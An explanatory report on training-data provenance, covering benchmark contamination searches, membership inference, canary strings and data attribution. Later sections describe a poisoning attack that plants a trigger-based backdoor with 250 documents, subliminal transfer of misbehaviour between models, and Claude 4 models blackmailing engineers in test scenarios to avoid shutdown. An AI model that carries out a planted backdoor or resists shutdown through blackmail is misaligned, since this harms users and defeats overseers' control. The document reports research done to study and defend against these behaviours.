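The simplest way to search for contamination is to look for identical text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) analysed ten large corpora and found material from well-known language tests in several of them. About half the documents in two of the corpora were duplicates, so a developer that deletes one copy of a leaked test may easily leave another.

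Better indexes have since made such searches much cheaper. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of text searchable with an index less than half that size, which can count a phrase in seconds. For each test question, they took every 50-character stretch that began at a new word and calculated what share of these stretches appeared somewhere in the corpus. They called a question clean if the share was below 20 per cent and dirty if it was 80 per cent or more. These are some of the dirty shares they found in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, and in two snapshots of Common Crawl:

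| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The researchers searched for SQuAD's reading passages, not the questions about them. Those passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may show only that a crawl contained a copy of an article. AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, so 10 per cent is three questions.

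Two Common Crawl snapshots taken weeks apart can differ enormously, so an EU summary that names Common Crawl without a version is no use for estimating contamination. A list of websites would be little better, because test questions reach the web through quiz sites, blogs and research papers that quote an example, and a blog's address doesn't show that it contains one. Among the contaminated entries in the training dataset DCLM-baseline, 83 per cent had the question and the correct answer together in the benchmark's own format.

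Xu and colleagues' search is case-sensitive, so it misses copies whose capitalisation has changed. Other searches first convert everything to lower case and remove common words, or look for documents that share many short sequences of words with a test. Looser rules find more altered copies but also more coincidental matches. Xu and colleagues found 0.1 per cent of BIG-Bench Hard in DCLM-baseline, while Meta reported 95 per cent for its own data. The corpora were different, but Meta's rule also counted much shorter overlaps.

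*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) judges matching rules by whether models do better on the questions the rules flag. It finds that larger Llama models generally gain more from the same contamination. Two models trained on identical data can therefore have the same c but scores inflated by different amounts.

No rule based on shared wording reliably catches a paraphrase. "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells nine. How many are left?" shares almost no sequences of words with "After selling nine of her 17 sheep, how many does a farmer still own?" A French translation would share even less. Software can compare meanings instead, but doing so for trillions of tokens takes a great deal of computation.

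Anthropic's filters left some test material in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, according to the model's system card (November 2025). Anthropic had removed documents with exact copies of test questions and answers, as well as documents that shared more than 40 per cent of their 20-token sequences with a test. The model later worked through an AIME maths problem and ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic investigated and found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and AI-generated answers had survived the filters.

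### Testing the model without its data

Most auditors can only query the finished model, for example by prompting it to reproduce the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix or details of the problem's text in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have included hints in its prompts, so OpenAI checked the strongest cases for hints.

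OpenAI concluded that improvements on this benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. Anthropic was less pessimistic in its Mythos card. When it removed every problem that one of its models might have memorised, the new model's lead over its predecessor shrank by at most 3.5 points. But that comparison can't rule out that a model learned answers without repeating any telltale wording.

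Auditors use membership inference to try to detect training texts that a model can't reproduce. A language model predicts each next token by assigning probabilities, and training on a text tends to raise the probabilities of its tokens. Auditors therefore look for texts whose tokens have unusually high probabilities. Some texts are predictable even if the model never trained on them, so the better tests adjust for this, for example by measuring how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text.

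Membership tests had good early results, but one popular test set, WikiMIA, was flawed. It compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the models had trained on, with articles from after the start of 2023, which they hadn't. The newer articles also described newer events in slightly different language, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could tell the two groups apart without consulting the model. One classifier, which only counted words, identified 94.7 per cent of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the new ones, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *CheckMIABench*. It easily beat the best membership test on the same data. *FiMMIA* (2025) found that the problem persists, with severe differences between the seen and unseen items in most of the recent test sets it checked.

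Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running six published membership tests on copies of the open Pythia models saved partway through training. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model has already processed at that point differ only by chance from those still to come. None of the tests distinguished the two groups significantly better than guessing. This comparison requires the exact order of the training data, which almost no commercial developer publishes.

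Other recent studies are slightly more encouraging. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on the open OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed AUC by up to 0.42, enough to make a test no better than guessing look excellent. They could build the comparison only because OLMo 2's training data is open and searchable.

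They also found that curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts, so detection is more useful for checking whether a model was trained on a maths benchmark than for checking whether it was trained on a novel.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a method that takes far more computing power. They trained more than 4,000 small language models on different random selections of text to learn how a model's predictions change when its training data includes a particular text. Under normal training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. It reached about 0.8 when a model trained on the same data ten times. No outside auditor could afford to train thousands of copies of a large commercial model.

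### Why most positive results can be wrong

A membership test is least reliable when few of the works it checks were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100. The test catches 20 per cent of the used works and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,405 | 9,485 |
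| All works | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 20 of the 515 flagged works, or 3.9 per cent, were in the training data. So even if the novelist's story is among the 515, the developer very probably did not use it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test would wrongly flag about 10 works, and two thirds of the works it flagged would be in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues' results show how far real tests are from that. Of the 1,000 texts that their method rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. But half of all the texts they tested were training data. If only 1 per cent had been, about 2.4 per cent of the texts above the same cut-off would have been training data.

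Checking a whole benchmark is easier than checking one story, because weak signals from 1,000 questions add up. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that identifying particular documents with a controlled error rate is harder than detecting signs that a model was trained on the collection as a whole. Its method can pick out some documents with strong evidence, which could at least give a copyright claimant leads to investigate.

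All these calculations require knowing the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate without comparison texts that could equally well have been in the training data but weren't. The framework also requires such texts and recommends documenting where they came from. So even an auditor who works only with the model needs some provenance records.

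A benchmark's makers can create their own comparison texts. For example, they could write 2,000 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. If a model assigns higher probability to the published questions, contamination and chance are almost the only possible explanations. The makers can also use the order of the questions, which is usually arbitrary. A model that assigns higher probability to the published order than to nearly every shuffled version was almost certainly trained on the file. This second test works only if the questions stayed in order and the auditor can see the model's probabilities. The novelist can't use either method with stories she has already published, and her unpublished drafts probably differ from them in quality.

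A developer could also defeat a membership test by paraphrasing works before training on them. Partly for this reason, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that current tests are poorly suited as evidence in copyright disputes.

### Canary strings

Benchmark makers have run a small opt-out scheme of their own since 2022. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put a unique random code, called a canary string, into their files and asked developers not to train on any document that contained it. Other benchmark makers copied the idea. Unlike robots.txt, a canary string stays with the text when someone copies the whole file to another site, but it is lost when someone pastes a single question into a forum.

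Developers have only partly respected the request. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the BIG-bench string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a follow-up post, lists GPT-4 and three Claude models that have also reproduced it. A model can't produce a long random code by chance, so the string must have been in these models' training data. It may have come from a page that only discussed it, but a developer that filtered on the string would have removed that page too. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so its appearance doesn't show which test leaked.

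According to the follow-up post, Google chooses to search for the text of benchmarks rather than filter on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it also catches questions that have lost their string. But it works only for benchmarks on Google's list, while filtering on the string would also protect tests that Google hasn't thought of. A developer can easily use both methods, which the commenter would have preferred.

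Anthropic says it removes documents with canary strings, yet Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the three Claude models in question. The reason isn't public, but unusual formatting might have hidden the string, since Anthropic found that such formatting let other test material through its filters. OpenAI now urges "strict adherence to canary strings", though its own GPT-4 could recite one.

The scheme depends entirely on developers' goodwill. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes, it won't stop a developer that wants to raise its scores by training on the test. But honest developers want reliable scores, and they lose almost nothing by excluding a few test files. If compliance is this patchy for benchmarks, authors have little reason to expect better when honoring a refusal means giving up useful text.

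The novelist could put her own random code in her stories. If a model completed the code, that would be good evidence that somebody had trained it on them. But this is unlikely to catch anyone, because models usually don't memorise text that appears only once in their training data. They reproduce the BIG-bench string because it appears on many pages.

### The records each check needs

Neither a source list nor a licence file is enough for most contamination checks:

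| Check | What the auditor needs | Source list enough? | Licence file enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the test published after data collection ended? | The latest collection date for all the data | Only if it gives dates | No |
| Does the data contain copied questions? | The text, or an index of it | No | No |
| Does it contain paraphrases or translations? | The text, and software that compares meanings | No | No |
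| Did the questions survive filtering, and how often did the model train on them? | Processing history, order and weight | No | No |
| Does membership inference suggest contamination? | The model's probabilities and reliable unseen texts | No | No |
| Can the model recite a canary string? | Only the model and the string | Not needed | Not needed |

A collection date is the easiest useful record to keep. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after the training cut-off of Claude Mythos Preview, so its problems couldn't have been in that model's training data. The EU's public summaries already include the dates of a developer's own crawls, but a dataset licensed after those crawls could still contain the test. A new problem can also resemble an older one in the training data.

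For older tests, the auditor needs the text itself. A hash of each document isn't enough, because a test question usually sits inside a longer page, and the hash covers the whole page. Hashes of short passages would work better. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus whose makers chose text mainly for its permissive licences. They still had to check it for contamination, so they hashed every 13-word sequence in the benchmarks and searched the corpus for matches. A licence file couldn't have replaced that search, because many benchmarks carry open licences, and a corpus of permissively licensed text can therefore still contain them.

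The makers of a private test could likewise give a developer only hashes of its questions, and the developer could search its corpus without receiving the questions themselves. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recommends that developers either release their training data or publish statistics on how much of each public test it contains. Statistics are the realistic option for licensed archives that developers are not allowed to share, although outsiders then have to trust the developer's search.

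A licence that gives auditors access to the text should also require the developer to keep it. A developer that relies on Article 4 can delete its copies after training, and may have to, in which case auditors can use only membership inference.

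## Whether provenance records help to explain model behaviour

An auditor who can search a training corpus for leaked test questions can also search it for the causes of bad behaviour. If a chatbot recites a stranger's home address, the auditor may well find the page that contains it. But if a model threatens its users, there may be no single page responsible, because the model could have learned the behaviour from thousands of unremarkable ones. So far, provenance records have helped researchers find harmful material in datasets much more than they have helped explain what models do.

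### Harmful images in open datasets

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the image dataset LAION-5B. Thiel could check the dataset because LAION had published its index of links and captions.

American law doesn't let most institutions view child abuse images, even to verify them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers who checked LAION's dataset therefore used tools such as PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of a picture and compares it with those of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says they passed the matches to child protection organisations without looking at them. They found 1,008 links to abuse images, and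 LAION withdrew the dataset.

LAION (2024) reissued the dataset the following August without 2,236 suspect links, at least half of which were probably dead already. It found the links by comparing hashes of its images with lists from child protection organisations and Stanford, so nobody had to open them. LAION had computed the hashes in early 2023 to stop anyone from slipping false images into the dataset. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new index and delete whatever the index no longer includes.

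This is the clearest success for provenance records, but it concerns the dataset, not the models already trained on it. The links also don't explain everything such a model might produce, since it may be able to combine what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is a later audit that looked for personal information in CommonPool, a similar collection of 12.8 billion images and captions. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, used software to read the text in the pictures and flag possible names and identity numbers, then checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards, passports and birth certificates. They estimate that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million faces that CommonPool's automatic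 blurring missed.

If an image generator produced somebody's résumé, an auditor could look for the original in CommonPool. But Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether any popular commercial model had been trained on the collection, and they note that a model won't necessarily leak personal information from its training data. CommonPool is also an index of links, and 21.4 per cent of the links they tried had failed by April 2025, so an auditor can't fully reconstruct what a developer downloaded two years earlier.

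Hong and colleagues argue for regulating the dataset rather than each model trained on it. That makes sense for a dataset that people have downloaded more than two million times.

### Matching an answer to its source

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can compare a model's answers with that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this by searching 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

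The search is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, and keeps those that are long and contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation.

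In one example, an OLMo model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool showed pages with the same words. In another, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. A user can open a matching page and judge whether it is reliable.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause. Suppose 5,000 pages give the date the Space Needle was built, and OLMoTrace shows ten of them. A developer who deleted those ten and retrained the model would almost certainly get the same answer. The model may also have learned the date mainly from pages that word it differently, which OLMoTrace can't match.

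Small changes can hide a real source, too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on longer ones each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. Still, an exact match is useful evidence when a model reproduces an unusual sentence or a private phone number, because few other documents could have supplied it.

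### Estimating what a document changed

Training-data attribution tries to measure cause directly. The influence of a document on an answer is the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(answer, trained on everything) − P(answer, trained on everything except the document)

If a model gives an answer 30 per cent of the time, and would give it 29 per cent of the time had it not been trained on the novelist's story, the story's influence on that answer is one percentage point. The obvious way to find the second number is to retrain the model without the story. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train, and had only 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every document in an OLMo model's training data this way would take 3.2 billion training runs.

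Researchers therefore estimate the effect from the finished model. They calculate how its weights would have to change to make the answer more likely, and how training on the document would change them. If the two changes point in a similar direction, the document probably contributed. The standard formula, called an influence function, is:

influence(d, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(q) and g(d) are the directions for the answer and the document, and H accounts for some changes to the weights mattering more than others. For a model with 4 billion weights, H would have 16 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The calculation also has to cover each document, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

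The estimates can also be badly wrong. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When only one document stated a fact, the attribution method TRAK found it about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced its success to almost nothing. This is discouraging because most facts appear many times on the web.

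Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the few words in a document that state the fact. The usual calculation multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that word. If the model has learned the fact well and p is 0.99, the most important word keeps only 1 per cent of its weight. They removed this factor and tested the result on another benchmark, by deleting the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. A larger fall in accuracy means that the method had found documents that mattered more:

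| Method | Fall in accuracy, usual calculation | Fall in accuracy, best corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

That is a big improvement, but these were tests of simple facts. Nobody has shown that the same methods can explain why a large commercial model flatters its users. On the invented facts, an ordinary keyword search beat most of the uncorrected methods. By contrast, *DATE-LM* (2025) found that attribution beat simpler searches in a test that planted false facts, such as that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using current methods for copyright or tracing misbehaviour. The same caution applies to collecting societies that hope to divide licence fees by each work's influence.

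### What 250 documents can do

An attacker can poison a model's training data to give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested how many poisoned documents this takes. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

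The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

No source list would reveal an attack this small, because an attacker could put all 250 pages on one obscure site that reaches the developer through Common Crawl. Checking a sample wouldn't help much either. An auditor who drew 0.1 per cent of the documents at random, as Hong and colleagues did, would have about a 22 per cent chance of drawing any of the 250. Even if the sample included one, the auditor of a set of 10 billion documents would have to notice it among 10 million.

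A full log with access to the text would be far more useful once somebody had found the trigger. The auditor could search for it, see which site the pages came from and when, and warn other developers who had copied the same site. The log probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because a web address and a date don't show whether a page is poisoned.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive a company's later safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They also didn't test models anywhere near the size of today's largest.

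### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even reading every document may not reveal the problem if another model wrote the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found that a tendency to misbehave could pass between models in the same way.

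Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased statements about subjects such as microscopes, and the student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points. It rose by 18 points even when the sentences contained insults about dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, dolphins and eagles.

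The effect seems to depend on a close relationship between the models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it did not appear when the teacher and student came from different original models. An auditor therefore most needs to know which model generated the data, and a record that lists only "synthetic data" omits this. Even the model's name isn't enough, because Gisler and colleagues' dolphin-loving teacher was an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a few extra sentences in its instructions. OpenAI has named the three older models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, but an auditor would also need to know what instructions they had and whether OpenAI had fine-tuned them first.

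The trait may also change between teacher and student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with one favourite colour can make its student favour a different one, so an auditor can't rely on looking for a teacher with the same trait.

It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a method that saves computing by training a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights. The effect was also fragile. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits usually faded or held steady as each generation of models trained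 the next. The effect is therefore a good reason to record which model generated the data, but weak evidence that hidden traits are spreading through commercial models.

### Stories about AI

Some behaviour may come from a whole genre of writing. The web is full of novels, news reports and research papers in which AI systems deceive or attack people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. In one, the model had to design a successor that would be loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

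| Training data | Bad choices, situations like those in the added texts | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the data. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even though the filter had flagged more than 9 per cent of the main training data. A developer who used the results to decide which authors to exclude would miss the more effective remedy.

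The results changed after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training as assistants. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. An auditor who had ranked the two by their training records would have put them in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

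In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the models' safety training hadn't covered situations in which they could act on their own, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier about how an AI behaves. The researchers think these earlier ideas "most likely" came from science fiction.

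They reached this view through experiments, not by tracing the behaviour to particular stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with new stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. That supports the general explanation, but new stories can correct a habit that earlier stories didn't cause. The headline of one press report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), presented this likely explanation as settled and left out the gap in safety training.

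The training text that influences a behaviour may not mention it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that training a model on plain statements about what it is changed its choices in situations the training never mentioned. Searching the data for "blackmail" or "shutdown" would miss an influence like that.

### Testing the model instead

These results support the view that auditors should test models rather than examine their training data. People are harmed by what a model does, whatever data it was trained on. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it, but few outsiders will see a large company's data. Tice and colleagues also found that later training can reverse the effect of earlier documents, and a test measures the model after all its training. Some newer methods inspect the model without needing its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), for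 example, uses the changes in a student model's weights to identify a trait it has acquired.

For deciding whether a model is safe to release, this view is largely right. If the tests show that a model blackmails people, a perfect log of lawful, carefully chosen documents is no defence. But testing has gaps that records can help to fill:

| What the auditor wants to know | Testing the model | Records of the data |
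|---|---|---|
| Does it misbehave in a known situation? | Shows this directly | At most suggest a risk |
| Does it have a backdoor? | Works only if the tester hits on the trigger | Can help to find the poisoned pages, if the text is available |
| Which other models might share the fault? | Requires a test of each one | Show which ones used the same data or the same teacher |
| Did the developer remove a harmful document? | Can't tell, since a model may know a text without repeating it | Show this for the dataset, but not for older models |
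| What caused the behaviour? | Can test an explanation by training on different data | Suggest explanations worth testing |

Backdoors are the strongest argument for keeping provenance records, because a poisoned model behaves normally in ordinary tests. Subliminal learning is another case where records and model testing work best together. Inspecting the text doesn't work, so Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it. An auditor can use the record to identify that model.

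Tracing a model's behaviour to particular texts requires knowing what was in the training data and being able to retrain the model without those texts. Tice and colleagues could compare the effects of different texts only because they controlled all of their models' training data. An outsider who suspects that a commercial model learned an unwanted behaviour from one collection can't retrain the model without it, and usually can't find out whether the developer used it. The developer can do both, so the most useful records for this purpose may be unpublished ones, provided that the developer keeps them and someone independent can request the retraining experiment.

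### Permission and safety

A record of consent doesn't show whether a document is safe to train on. Souly and colleagues began their poisoned documents with public-domain text and filled the rest with random text. An attacker could publish such pages under a licence that lets anyone use them, and a developer that trained only on permitted material would accept them. The same developer would have to leave out the novelist's reserved story about a lighthouse keeper, even though it would be harmless.

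The image datasets contain the same mixture. When LAION cleaned its index, it also removed links that appeared on a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch thought might expose children's private details. The pictures weren't illegal, and a photographer could have licensed every one of them without the children or their parents knowing. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's standard download program ignores a website's current robots.txt file but respects notices attached to individual images. Making the program obey robots.txt would remove pictures from sites that refuse crawlers, but a picture of a passport on any other site would stay in the dataset.

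Licensing can make data somewhat safer as a side effect. A stranger can't easily add 250 pages to a newspaper's archive, and if something in the archive turns out to be harmful, the developer knows whom to contact. Norway's newspaper agreement already has a procedure for removing such articles. But the same archive may contain decades of licensed articles about robots killing people. A developer therefore needs to record separately whether it may use a document and what it has checked the document for, and a change to one record shouldn't automatically change the other.
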